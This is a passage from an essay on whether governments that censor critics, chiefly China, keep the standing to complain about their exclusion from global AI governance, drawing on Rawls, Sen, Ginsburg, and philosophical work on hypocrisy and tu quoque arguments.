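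A government that jails people for such protests fails this test. In December 2008 Liu Xiaobo and about 300 other Chinese citizens published Charter 08, an appeal for elections, free speech and independent courts. Under Rawls's rule the government owed them a reasoned answer, but a Beijing court sentenced Liu to eleven years in prison for inciting subversion. He died in custody in 2017. China has large consultative assemblies, but they don't meet Rawls's condition if critics can't safely object to the official answer.

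Milder cases are harder to judge. A government might license newspapers and ban opposition parties, but still listen to objections, answer them and leave the objectors alone. That counts as silencing on a broad definition, but Rawls might accept it, because he doesn't require full freedom of speech. Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, describes his list of human rights as minimalist and contentious. Liberal critics complain that the idea of decency excuses oppression. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* answers them by distinguishing between using state power to curtail difference and using it to oppress. Kazanistan's rule about high office might be an acceptable use of state power under that distinction, but Liu's sentence would not be.

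Rawls therefore rejects the claim that every state is owed equal respect however it governs at home. But the penalty for failing his test is limited. He calls a government that honours most human rights but gives its people no meaningful political role a benevolent absolutism, and he allows it to defend itself against attack. He reserves outside pressure, and in grave cases intervention, for "outlaw states" that are aggressive or violate basic human rights. His scheme does not imply that the people of a benevolent absolutism don't matter, or that their government is wrong when it says a standards committee has shut the country out.

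A Chinese official could also reply that Rawls was working out how liberal peoples should conduct their foreign policy, so liberal peoples apply the test. This is close to the arrangement that the white paper attacks as an "exclusive governing club". Rawls tried to soften the problem by having decent peoples agree to the same principles, but a people that fails the test has no part in that agreement. His account is better as a guide to which governments deserve respect than as a membership rule for a body dealing with a shared danger, where an untrustworthy government may be the one that most needs to be included.

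### The Bangkok Declaration and Sen's reply

Asian governments made a similar argument about human rights in the spring of 1993, when their representatives met in Bangkok to prepare for a UN world conference in Vienna. The *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), known as the Bangkok Declaration and published by the Japanese centre HURIGHTS OSAKA, calls for a more democratic UN and more representation of developing countries in its human rights centre. It also asserts every country's right to determine its political system, opposes the use of human rights as "an instrument of political pressure" and discourages donors from attaching human rights conditions to aid.

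The governments combined a complaint about exclusion with a request that outsiders leave them alone. The complaint could have been justified even if the request was not. The declaration is more moderate than its reputation suggests, since the governments affirmed that human rights are universal and that nothing justifies violating them. They added that "national and regional particularities" were significant, but they didn't use the phrase "Asian values".

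That phrase belongs to a stronger argument, which Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew championed. He argued that Asians value order and discipline more than individual freedom, so political rights matter less in Asia than in the West. In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied that Asia has about 60 percent of the world's people and no single set of values. The Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts on religious tolerance carved in stone in the third century BC. Confucius, whom defenders of authoritarian rule like to quote, advised a follower to tell his prince the truth even if it offended him.

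Sen also found little evidence that authoritarian rule makes economies grow faster. China and South Korea had grown quickly under it, but Botswana, a democracy, was among the world's fastest-growing countries. He thought the policies behind East Asia's success, such as land reform, schooling and openness to trade, did not require repression.

Sen's argument closest to the dispute about AI concerns the use of anticolonial language to defend restrictions on rights. Lee had declared that Singapore was "not a client state of America". Sen agreed that this was true, and welcome, but asked what it had to do with the political liberties of Singaporeans. The people whose rights were in dispute were Asians, and nothing the West had done could weaken their claims. The same reasoning applies to a Vietnamese blogger who wants to criticise her government's use of facial recognition. Western dominance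 of AI standards may be unfair to Vietnam, but it gives Vietnamese officials no reason to arrest her. Sen's argument also implies that arresting her wouldn't make Western dominance of the standards fair, although he didn't draw this conclusion himself.

Many Asians had already rejected the idea that their governments spoke for them, a disagreement the delegations in Bangkok did not convey. According to Green Left's *Human rights*, Asian non-governmental organisations declared, before the governments issued their text in 1993, that international solidarity over human rights did not encroach on sovereignty. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Our Common Humanity Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998) dismissed "Asian values" as "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism.

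Governments at the Vienna conference compromised in June 1993. In the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), they kept the reference to regional particularities but agreed that all states must protect human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. China now takes credit in its white paper for a constructive role in drafting the declaration. The declaration is hard to reconcile with the idea that sovereign equality shields a government's treatment of its critics from outside comment.

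### Ginsburg on authoritarian international law

Ginsburg starts from an account of international law that Chinese diplomats would mostly accept. On the classical view, the law helps governments of different types deal with one another and sets no standard for which type is best. He calls this regime-neutral law and distinguishes it from pro-democratic law, such as treaties that protect voting rights, and from authoritarian international law, which governments design to prolong authoritarian rule and extend its reach.

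His explanation begins with the premise that all leaders want to stay in office. Authoritarian leaders usually have more to fear from rivals and protesters at home than from foreign armies, and they may lose their freedom or their lives if they lose power. So they value international cooperation that helps them control opponents, and are wary of independent courts and public commitments that might embarrass them.

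The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is his clearest example. In 2001 its members signed a convention against terrorism, separatism and extremism. The last two were new and rather vague terms in international law. Many extradition treaties let a state refuse to hand over someone wanted for a political offence, but some drop this protection if another treaty obliges both states to prosecute or extradite. By writing separatism and extremism into a treaty, the members could remove the protection from some dissidents. After a riot in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, in July 2009, Kyrgyzstan detained the organisers of a protest against China. Kazakhstan and Russia extradited suspects and dissidents at China's request.

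These governments had all joined the organisation as equals, and none interfered in another's affairs without consent. Sovereign equality did not protect the dissidents, because it governs how states treat one another.

Giving every state an equal vote can still lead to a treaty that worries human rights groups. In November 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 88 to 58, with 34 abstentions, for a cybercrime resolution that Russia backed as a step towards a new treaty. Human rights groups warned that the treaty could criminalise ordinary online behaviour. The Assembly adopted a convention in December 2024, this time without a vote and with human rights safeguards that critics thought too weak.

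Ginsburg's categories help separate demands that governments make together about AI. A seat for Laos on a body that designs safety tests is regime-neutral. A rule obliging AI companies to help any government identify its critics from their chatbot conversations would be authoritarian law, even if every state had an equal vote on it. China's 2023 demand that AI suppliers obey the laws of the countries they sell to falls between the two, because its effect depends on what those laws require.

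Other scholars think Ginsburg draws the contrast between democratic and authoritarian governments too sharply. Hurd (2020) replies that both use law as a tool for their own goals. *Imperial Overstretch of International Law* adds that international institutions are themselves undemocratic, above all the Security Council. Ginsburg partly agrees. He acknowledges that democracies have outsourced the repression of terrorists, imposed financial sanctions without due process and propped up dictators. He answers that their citizens can vote such governments out, though people in other countries who suffer the effects cannot.

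One of his findings supports the complaint of exclusion. Democracies have concluded more treaties since 1945, brought more cases to international courts and taken a larger part in lawmaking bodies than other states, so they produced much of general international law. This may partly be because authoritarian governments preferred not to bind themselves, but a government that joins the system late is still right that others wrote most of the rules.

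### A seat, a vote and credibility

Suppose every state had one vote on a body that investigates AI accidents, and two members sent it conflicting reports about the same power failure. Sovereign equality would entitle both to submit a report, comment on the other's and vote on what to do next, but it would not make the reports equally believable. States have equal legal status because the law ignores the differences between them, but credibility depends on some of those differences, such as whether a ministry published accurate figures last time.

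When Wang asks that every country's voice be "heard", he could mean that each country should get to speak, or that others should take seriously what it says. The Charter supports letting each country speak. A government that claims it should be taken seriously has to rely on Fricker's rule that trust should fit the evidence, and sovereign equality does not strengthen that claim.

Tom Robinson, in Fricker's example, was allowed to speak in court, but the jury was too prejudiced to believe him. Conversely, a committee with no Kenyan member might read a Kenyan engineer's paper, believe it and change a safety standard because of it. Kenya could not then complain of testimonial injustice, but it could still fairly object that it had no vote.

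A seat matters more for hermeneutical injustice, because the people who draft a list of AI harms decide what it can describe. But a state's seat may not help the people who need it. Chinese authorities have used facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. A Chinese delegate is unlikely to propose adding this use to the list, and a Uyghur who proposed it at home would risk prison. Equal representation would add her government's understanding of harm to the standard, but not her own.

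The UN's new bodies partly separate the two kinds of claim. States speak as equals in the Global Dialogue, while the experts on the scientific panel serve as individuals rather than as delegates. But governments voted on the panel's membership, so states still have some influence over the assessment of evidence.

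## The view that governments which silence dissent lose standing to complain

In July 2026, Xi Jinping warned in Shanghai of a new injustice in AI. Civicus Monitor's *China* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities arrested an activist, Zhang Yi, that same month for showing a photograph of the Dalai Lama. Someone who learns both facts may agree with Xi that developing countries deserve more say over AI, and still feel that he is the wrong person to complain. On this view he lacks standing, the moral position that entitles a party to blame others or demand an answer from them.

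### Cohen and Wallace on blame from the wrong person

In *Casting the First Stone*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2006) asked who may condemn terrorists. He began with a 2003 BBC interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen argued that this condemnation was out of place coming from Israel, without claiming that the principle was false.

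A person can discredit a critic in this way by accusing him of similar wrongs ("look who's talking") or of complicity in the act he condemns, because he ordered it, supplied the means or left her no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Cohen's explanation that someone who answers like this disputes the critic's right to make the criticism "in a posture of judgment", not whether the criticism is sound. So a European diplomat who answers Xi by mentioning Zhang Yi may embarrass him, but she has not shown that Lesotho has a vote in AI governance.

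Critics can use Cohen's method against him. A later article, also called *Casting the first stone*, argues that his condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and came from anger, so he had no standing to voice it. Another philosopher could presumably challenge that critic's standing to judge Cohen, and the discussion would then no longer be about the civilians.

R. Jay Wallace's 2010 article "Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons" argues that hypocritical blame is wrong because it violates people's equal standing. Blame is unpleasant, and everyone has an interest in avoiding it. Wallace thinks that a person who blames others therefore commits himself to examining his own conduct by the same standard. A hypocrite exposes others to blame but shields himself, and so treats his own interest in avoiding blame as more important than theirs.

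Wallace was writing about individuals, but his idea of self-scrutiny suggests why silencing critics might damage a government's standing more than its other faults do. A person can examine her conscience alone, but a government depends largely on journalists, judges, opposition politicians and dissenting officials to find its faults. If it jails them, it loses much of its ability to scrutinise itself, whereas a corrupt government that leaves the newspapers alone keeps that ability.

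### Fritz and Miller's argument

In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018), Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame others. They imagine Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the entrance test for American law schools. Jeff finds out about Kate and reproaches her, and she asks who he is to blame her. On their account, Jeff loses the right to blame her if he is disposed to blame other people for cheating but not himself, without a good reason for the difference. Cheating alone doesn't disqualify him, and Kate's retort would lose its force if he felt remorse and blamed himself as well.

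The version of the argument for governments uses the norm that people should get a hearing on decisions that affect them. The first six steps follow Fritz and Miller, with a government in place of a person, and the last two apply the result to a government that silences critics.

1. If a government is hypocritical about this norm, it is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not to blame itself, and has no good reason for the difference.
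2. If it has that disposition, it rejects the impartiality of morality where this norm is concerned.
3. If it rejects impartiality here, it rejects the equality of persons here.
4. If it rejects the equality of persons here, it rejects the very thing that gives it a right to blame others for breaking the norm.
5. If it rejects what gives it that right, it forfeits the right.
6. So a government that is hypocritical about the norm forfeits the right to blame others for breaking it.
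7. A government that demands a hearing abroad, punishes people who seek one at home and sees nothing to blame in this is hypocritical about the norm.
8. So it forfeits the right to blame others for refusing to hear the people affected.

Fritz and Miller defend the fifth step with the case of a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance. His claim rested on being their son, and he has rejected that relationship.

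A government loses standing to complain only about violations of the norm on which it is hypocritical. *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame* (Fritz and Miller, 2019) denies that a blamer needs a good character in general. It describes a federal jail in Brooklyn that lost power in January 2019 and went without it for a week of severe cold. The prisoners had a right to be angry with the warden, even if they were guilty of crimes. By the same reasoning, China's record on industrial pollution, for example, has no bearing on whether it may complain about exclusion. A government can also regain standing. South Korea jailed dissidents under military rule in the 1980s, but a later government that sincerely condemned this could blame others for doing the same.

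Step 7 is easy to dispute. A Chinese diplomat can reply that the principle covers only states, so his government isn't breaking the rule it preaches. That reply is weaker when officials complain on behalf of people rather than states, as they often do. Fritz and Miller also classify wrongs broadly, counting cheating in a spelling quiz and cheating on the law test as breaches of one norm, and starting a bar fight as a breach of another. Whether shutting Lesotho out of a committee and jailing a blogger breach the same norm depends on why a seat for Lesotho matters. If it matters because it lets Lesotho's people be heard, the two wrongs are fairly similar.

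The fourth step may also fail for governments. It assumes that the right to blame comes only from the equality of persons, and a government isn't a person. Fritz and Miller concede in a note that the right would survive if it had a second source, though they know of none. In disputes between states, a plausible second source is their equal legal status, which a state does not reject by jailing its own citizens. A government that says "you have wronged our state" can therefore probably keep its standing. If it says "you have wronged the people of Africa by ignoring them", it relies on the equality of persons and the argument applies in full.

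### Domestic censorship in China and elsewhere

Fritz and Miller treat frequent wrongdoing as evidence of hypocrisy rather than as part of its definition, because a person who keeps doing something probably doesn't blame himself for it. There is a good deal of such evidence about China. Freedom House's *China* gives the country 9 points out of 100 in *Freedom on the Net 2026*, the same as a year earlier. China scored 7 out of 25 for internet access, 2 out of 35 for limits on content and 0 out of 40 for users' rights.

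Beijing has some reason to distrust Freedom House, an American organisation that has long relied on US government grants, but a senior Chinese official has published figures consistent with its findings. Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, wrote that more than 60 special operations between 2021 and 2025 had removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" and acted against 170 million accounts. David Cowhig (2026) translated the article in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*. The totals presumably include fraud and pornography, so they don't measure political censorship. Zhuang presents the removals as an achievement, which may be more revealing than the totals and is what one would expect of a government that isn't inclined to blame itself.

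China applies similar controls to AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites the subversion of state power or harms the national image. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued technical requirements for testing compliance. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. The developer also needs a bank of questions that the model should *not* refuse, some of them about China's political system, so it can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions. A Chinese user who asks a chatbot whether the government should consult people about AI is therefore using a product whose politics the government has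 already vetted.

Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) also raises concerns about the use of AI to watch politically "sensitive" people, and cites Hong Kong's plans for an AI-powered "City Brain". The system was only planned in September 2026, so it is weaker evidence than the rules on chatbots.

Iran's case is starker. In January 2026 its government brutally repressed a protest movement, and later in the year it imposed the longest nationwide internet shutdown Freedom House has recorded (*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, 2026). The authorities also rebuilt internet services so that only a privileged few could reach global platforms. The January repression came before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February. War may give a government good reasons for some restrictions, but it is hard to see how it could justify reserving the global internet for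 a favoured group. Iran has since joined WAICO, whose founders promise wider access to AI.

Russia has tightened its control of internet providers, which lets it keep state-approved websites running while it cuts people off from the rest of the internet. In India, Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order platforms to block content, and the rules keep those orders confidential. But Indian citizens can challenge the government in court or vote against it, so India has more ways to scrutinize itself than China, Iran or Russia.

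### Four things a government might lose

People who say that a government has "no right to talk" may mean any of four things. The example of Arvenia, the imaginary landlocked state that closes newspapers but speaks for twelve coastal states at their written request, helps to separate them. Suppose Arvenia's delegate accuses the committee on ship-steering AI of behaving disgracefully. He adds that Arvenian traders lost cargo in nine accidents last year, that the twelve states want seats, and that Arvenia wants one too because all its imports pass through those states' ports.

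His remark about disgraceful behaviour is blame, and Arvenia may lack the standing to blame. On the philosopher Ori Herstein's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, blame adds to the reasons a wrongdoer already has, because the blamer is demanding a response. If the blamer is a hypocrite, the wrongdoer may set that demand aside without considering its merits, but the other reasons remain. The committee may ignore Arvenia's indignation, but it still has to consider that the twelve states bear the risk of collisions.

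Whether to believe Arvenia's figure of nine accidents depends on its credibility as a witness. The committee should ask whether Arvenia's past figures were accurate and whether anyone independent can verify these accidents. Closing newspapers may well make verification harder, but not because it makes Arvenia a hypocrite. If Arvenia had closed newspapers but never complained about anyone else's refusal to listen, it would not be a hypocrite, and its figure would be just as hard to verify.

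Hypocrisy can still affect credibility indirectly. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, points out that a charge of hypocrisy casts doubt on whether the blamer sincerely holds the principle. Isserow and Klein argue that hypocrites undermine their moral authority, their status within a moral community, which is a wider loss than forfeiting the right to blame. If Arvenia promised everyone a hearing in a new organisation of its own, the charge would give listeners good reason to doubt that promise, but much less reason to doubt its count of accidents.

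Arvenia's authority to represent the twelve comes from their letter, and it would keep that authority however hypocritical its delegate was. Its authority to speak for its own people is more doubtful, because nobody can treat their silence as agreement when the government closes newspapers that disagree. Here too, the censorship would weaken Arvenia's claim even if it had never preached openness.

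Arvenia's claim to a seat of its own depends on how much the decisions affect it, or on the committee's membership rules. Fritz and Miller say that some rights, such as the right to respect as a moral agent, are inalienable, and that nobody forfeits them by rejecting their basis. A committee seat is not that fundamental. But the traders who lost their cargo didn't close the newspapers, and denying Arvenia a seat would penalise them for what their government did.

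### Bell's critique of standing

The philosopher Macalester Bell argues that hypocrites keep even the right to blame. In "The Standing to Blame: A Critique" (2013), she points out that nobody thinks people lose this right by being mean, petty or arrogant when they blame others, and she sees no reason to treat hypocrisy differently. Fritz and Miller answer that an arrogant person can apply the same rule to himself as to everyone else, whereas a hypocrite exempts himself. Their reply seems fair, at least for individuals.

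Bell also argues that blame can teach and motivate people whatever the blamer's character. Fritz and Miller object that she confuses the value of blaming with the right to do it. They are right to distinguish the two, but value may matter more than rights when a government is complaining about a safety standard. Little harm is done if Kate ignores Jeff's reproach, but a committee that ignores a sound complaint because a hypocrite made it may hurt people who had no part in the hypocrisy.

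Bell also worries that almost nobody would have standing to blame, since almost everyone has lied or cheated at some time. Fritz and Miller reply that past wrongdoing doesn't by itself remove standing, because a person who would blame herself equally has no hypocritical disposition. Their example is Nina, who lies out of weakness, feels awful each time and may still blame other liars. This reply works less well for governments, which seldom express guilt about anything they are still doing. A strict test might leave very few of them with standing to blame anyone.

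The question "who are you to complain?" is more useful for opening a discussion than as a reason to end one. Philip Yaure, in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter*, thinks that challenges to standing can start a dialogue in which both sides come to understand the alleged wrong better. Frédéric Mégret (2025), in *Just Criticism?*, similarly wants states to treat human rights criticism as part of a relationship with the state they criticise. A delegate could ask China whether Chinese researchers may publicly disagree with their government's position on AI safety, and then carry on discussing Lesotho's vote.

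### The same test for democracies and for China's partners

Exclusion claims are often themselves charges of hypocrisy. Rich democracies say that AI should benefit everyone and that its rules should be open, and poorer countries complain that these democracies don't act on those principles. Dustin Lewis's *International Law and State Allegations of Double Standards* (2025) finds that states often accuse each other of double standards, in disputes ranging from human rights to sanctions.

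The United States gave its critics a good example of apparent hypocrisy. Four months after launching its partnership for inclusive AI, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including Kenya, India and Brazil, while exempting eighteen close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. American officials intended the caps to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Under Fritz and Miller's test, a good reason would clear them of hypocrisy, so the charge depends on whether such broad caps were necessary.

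Small groups of democracies have also written rules they wanted others to adopt. In October 2023 the Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, published a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The following year, after the text was settled, the group invited other countries to join a "Friends Group".

The United States still has a far better record on freedom of speech than China, though it is getting worse. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Freedom House still rates the American internet "free", a category that covers only 9.1 percent of the world's users. But its score has fallen substantially, partly because federal authorities have monitored online activists and prosecuted journalists who covered protests in Minnesota against immigration enforcement. Whether the country has lost its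 standing to criticise Chinese censorship as a result depends on who makes the criticism. The administration that brings such cases is poorly placed to complain about Zhang Yi's arrest. American courts and newspapers can still condemn both the arrest and the prosecutions, and if they count as part of the country, it can still blame itself to some extent.

Governments also use these charges to avoid criticism. The Munich Security Conference notes that some governments use accusations of Western double standards to attack the idea of universal rules. China publishes a report on human rights in the United States most years, largely in response to the State Department's reports on China. Each government can accurately cite the other's failings without helping the people described in either report.

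China's partners have better standing to complain than China does, though some have less than others. More than 140 governments co-sponsored its 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, and many of them tolerate criticism at home. Co-sponsoring it does not make them complicit in China's arrests, because complicity requires playing a part in the wrong itself. But some have gone further to protect China. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. Senegal, which later became a founding member of WAICO, voted against the debate, and Brazil abstained.

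In a similar case from Fritz and Miller, Olivia blames herself and everyone else for lying, except Paige, with whom she is infatuated. They conclude that Olivia lacks standing too, because making an unfair exception for a favourite also rejects impartiality. On that reasoning, Senegal's vote weakened its right to blame rich countries for not listening, however free its own newspapers were. But standing can return when the disposition to make such exceptions changes, and Senegalese voters elected a new government in 2024.

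Uruguay is much harder to fault because it has free elections and a free press. It spoke for China and Iran, among other governments, when it delivered the G77's statement in Geneva, but it has no part in jailing their critics. A delegate who walked out on Xi's speech because of Zhang Yi would not have the same reason to walk out on Uruguay's.

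## The view that a claim should be judged apart from the government making it

Some people think delegates should judge whether poorer countries have too little say over AI from membership lists, voting rules and those countries' own statements, whichever government raises the question. A delegate who walked out on Xi's speech would still have to decide this. The advice is good when a claim is easy to check, but it is harder to follow when listeners have to take a government's word for something, or when that government is offering to run the solution.

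### When hypocrisy is evidence

In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair airliner to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board, Roman Protasevich. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry accused them of double standards. It cited the Bolivian president's plane, which landed in Vienna in 2013 after European governments closed their airspace to it because of a false rumour that Edward Snowden was aboard. This kind of reply is called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". The 2013 incident could not show that Belarus acted lawfully in 2021.

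Logic textbooks treat *tu quoque* as a fallacy, and the philosopher Aikin (2008) agrees about the simplest version in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*. His example is a father who smokes and tells his son not to. The son's retort, "You smoke, too!", doesn't show that cigarettes are safe. But Aikin thinks the retort has some force, because a speaker's inconsistency can be indirect evidence of other things.

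One of these is insincerity, but Aikin says it can be inferred only if the person ignores his own advice regularly, in similar circumstances and at around the time he gives it. A vegetarian who once gives in to a plate of ribs is weak-willed rather than insincere. A father who stays up later than his small son is not applying a double standard, because children need more sleep.

A charge against Xi meets these conditions fairly well. In Shanghai in 2026, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, takes this as an attack on American technology restrictions. Its *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) calls it "particularly rich", because Beijing itself treats trade, data and access to rare earths as security matters. China restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025,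 so the two cases are similar and close in time. This is reasonable evidence that Xi does not hold the principle as a general one. It is not evidence about whether American chip controls go further than security requires, which depends on what the chips can do and who would get them. Lumer's *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments* (2011) describes the traditional view that such replies are legitimate requests for coherence but not good arguments, and ASPI's charge fits that description.

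Inconsistency can also be evidence of incompetence. Aikin says he wouldn't take marriage advice from a man who beats his wife. Similarly, a government with little experience of listening to critics may give poor advice on designing an institution that has to listen to them, even if it means well.

If a person has every reason and the means to follow his own advice and still doesn't, the advice may be impracticable. China has repeatedly called for open sharing of AI models. In July 2026 Kendra Schaefer noted in the DigiChina forum that people were speculating about how long Chinese companies could keep sharing theirs, since training costs were rising and powerful models were becoming riskier to release. If China stopped, its critics would call it a hypocrite. On Aikin's reasoning, they should also ask whether full openness is too expensive or too dangerous for anyone.

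Sometimes hypocrisy even supports the speaker's complaint. Al Gore campaigns against carbon emissions but travels by plane. Aikin replies that if a man with such strong motives and ample means can't avoid flying, few alternatives exist. He calls this reply "tu quoque judo", because it turns the force of the accusation against the accuser. A Kenyan minister who used an American chatbot to draft a speech against dependence on foreign AI could answer her critics the same way. China can't defend its censorship this way, because foreign chip restrictions don't force it to arrest anyone.

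Other accusations are about what a government *would* do. *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, by Anderson, Aikin and Casey, discusses this type. Johanna Costigan gives an example in the DigiChina forum: Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government's data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, however often it calls for respect for other cultures. She is probably right, but a prediction about Taiwan is weaker evidence of insincerity than an actual export restriction. Critics also make a prediction when they say that China would shut others out if it led in AI. Their prediction is a reason to guard against Chinese dominance, but it doesn't make anyone else's dominance fair.

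### Arguments and testimony

Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her car needs new brake pads. He takes off a wheel, measures the pad at 2 millimetres and shows her the handbook's minimum of 3. This is an argument, and because she can check each step, it doesn't matter that he makes money from fitting brakes. If he says only that he looked and the pads are worn, he is giving testimony, and she has to rely partly on his honesty and skill. It then matters that he profits from the repair, and whether he has overcharged her before.

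A charge of hypocrisy can weaken testimony but doesn't refute an argument. Aikin points out that if a critic can't find fault with an argument, attacking the speaker adds nothing and may be a way to change the subject when the critic is losing. Scientific American warns that such charges tend to cut short examination of what the speaker said.

But few listeners can check everything. The mechanic may have measured the worst of eight pads. Aikin describes a speaker's insincerity or incompetence as "meta evidence" about his arguments. Either gives listeners reason to suspect that he has cherry-picked his evidence or ignored standard objections, even if they can't find the flaw themselves. Listeners who know little about the subject, such as a foreign ministry with no AI engineers reading a Chinese or American policy paper, need this evidence most.

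### Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai

Li Qiang's July 2025 speech proposing what became WAICO mixes statements that a listener can check with others that need some trust.

| Type of statement | What Li said | What a listener should do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | A few countries and companies hold the key resources, and global governance is fragmented | Consult independent records of chips, data centres and governing bodies |
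| Report about China | China promotes open-source AI and is willing to share its technology | Check the published models, and treat the rest as a promise |
| Claim on behalf of others | AI's risks have caused widespread concern, and the Global South needs help to build capacity | Ask the people and governments concerned |
| Demand | Countries should agree on common rules soon, keep AI under human control and set up a new organisation | Weigh the reasons, the alternatives and who would gain |

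A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral quotes Li as saying that "key resources and capabilities are concentrated in a few countries and a few enterprises". People can accept this without trusting him. His statement is accurate, but it omits that China is one of those countries. Bilal Habib Qazi, a research analyst in Islamabad, writes in Asia Times (2026) that many developing economies have watched a contest between a handful of American and Chinese firms.

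His statement about fragmented governance can also be checked by listing the bodies that deal with AI, which now include WAICO.

Li warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" could lead to an "exclusive game", which Dawn took as a reference to American efforts to hold back Chinese AI. A listener can judge this prediction without knowing how sincere he was. One piece of evidence against it is that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled leading American ones in January 2025, more than two years after the chip controls began. But Li described "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" as a bottleneck, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and a country without China's money and engineers would find it harder to work around such limits.

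Listeners tend to believe a government that admits a weakness. Li's admission of a chip shortage also helped his case against restrictions, so it was less of a concession than it might seem. The English reports from two Chinese state outlets, CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) and China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), mention neither the shortage nor the "exclusive game", which gave their readers a milder account of the speech than Bloomberg's.

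Some of Li's other reports about China have to be taken more on trust than others. Outsiders can check part of what he said about open source, because anyone can download China's open models, but they can't check his statement that China "attaches great importance" to global governance. His offer to share technology was a statement of intent, and in July 2026 Xi attached numbers to it that other governments can check: 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

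Li was fairly careful about speaking for other countries. His offer to help the Global South assumes that it wants Chinese training and products, but he didn't say it had asked for them. Xi went further when he later described WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call. No study of chips or data centres could confirm his claim, so a listener would have to compare it with what those countries had asked for at the UN.

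A listener has to judge a demand by the reasons for it, because demands are neither true nor false. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that Premier Li spoke at a ceremony and called for rules based on broad consensus. Anne Bouverot, the French president's AI envoy, also spoke there and asked for a framework "giving each and everyone an opportunity to have their views taken into account". A listener who accepts this principle from Bouverot has no good reason to reject it from Li. But Li also asked other countries to join an organisation that China would help to run and now hosts. His government's record is directly relevant to that request, because it is evidence of how China would act in that role.

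### The people a complaint describes

Costigan writes that policymakers in Washington "are primed to dismiss" what Xi says about protecting the diversity of civilisations, though they aren't his intended audience. If they also dismiss what he says about exclusion, China loses little and may even gain, because it can tell Lesotho that nobody else will listen. If the complaint is true, Lesotho loses more, because the countries that could give it a say have an excuse not to. Officials who reject whatever a rival says also allow the rival to make them ignore a true claim simply by stating it.

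The United States faced a similar problem during the Cold War. Soviet officials answered American criticism by pointing to racial segregation, which was real. Some American politicians dismissed demands for civil rights as communist propaganda, which made it harder for black Americans to get a hearing. The Justice Department, by contrast, argued in its 1952 brief to the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education* that discrimination was giving material to communist propagandists, and that this was a reason to rule against segregated schools. The Court ruled against them in 1954.

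Among writers on AI governance, Qazi comes close to the view that a claim should be judged apart from its speaker. He thinks Xi's appeal answers a real anxiety in developing countries. He thinks Beijing is also building influence and the power to set standards, but that this "does not make the initiative insincere". He argues that even an invitation shaped by China's interests is "worth engaging with rather than dismissing" for countries used to following other people's rules. He would judge the initiative by whether the training places and cooperation centres materialise.

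ASPI reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes China's efforts as "largely self-serving" and warns that Global South countries "should not be fooled". It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to foreign models, talent and chips because it needs them at this stage.

ASPI and Qazi disagree less than they seem to. ASPI does not deny that poorer countries lack AI capacity, and it expects them to welcome help with it. It objects to letting an authoritarian power write the rules. Qazi also sees a risk that WAICO will become a place where a rising power sets the terms for smaller states, but he thinks they should take part and find out whether it does. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO and ASPI receives money from the Australian government, so a reader might suspect either of bias, but can assess the reasons both give without deciding whether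 they are biased.

### Stanley on propaganda

The American philosopher Jason Stanley's account of propaganda raises a more serious problem for this view. VoegelinView's *Propaganda and Democracy* explains that Stanley rejects the usual assumption that propaganda must be false or insincere. If he is right, a listener could verify every sentence of a speech and still be a victim of propaganda.

*Precis of How Propaganda Works* (Stanley, 2016) defines "undermining propaganda" as an argument that uses an ideal to serve a goal that tends to undermine that ideal. When the American South left the Union to protect slavery, its defenders appealed to freedom. Their audience could miss the contradiction because of racism, an example of what Stanley calls a flawed ideology, a set of beliefs that stops people from learning something important.

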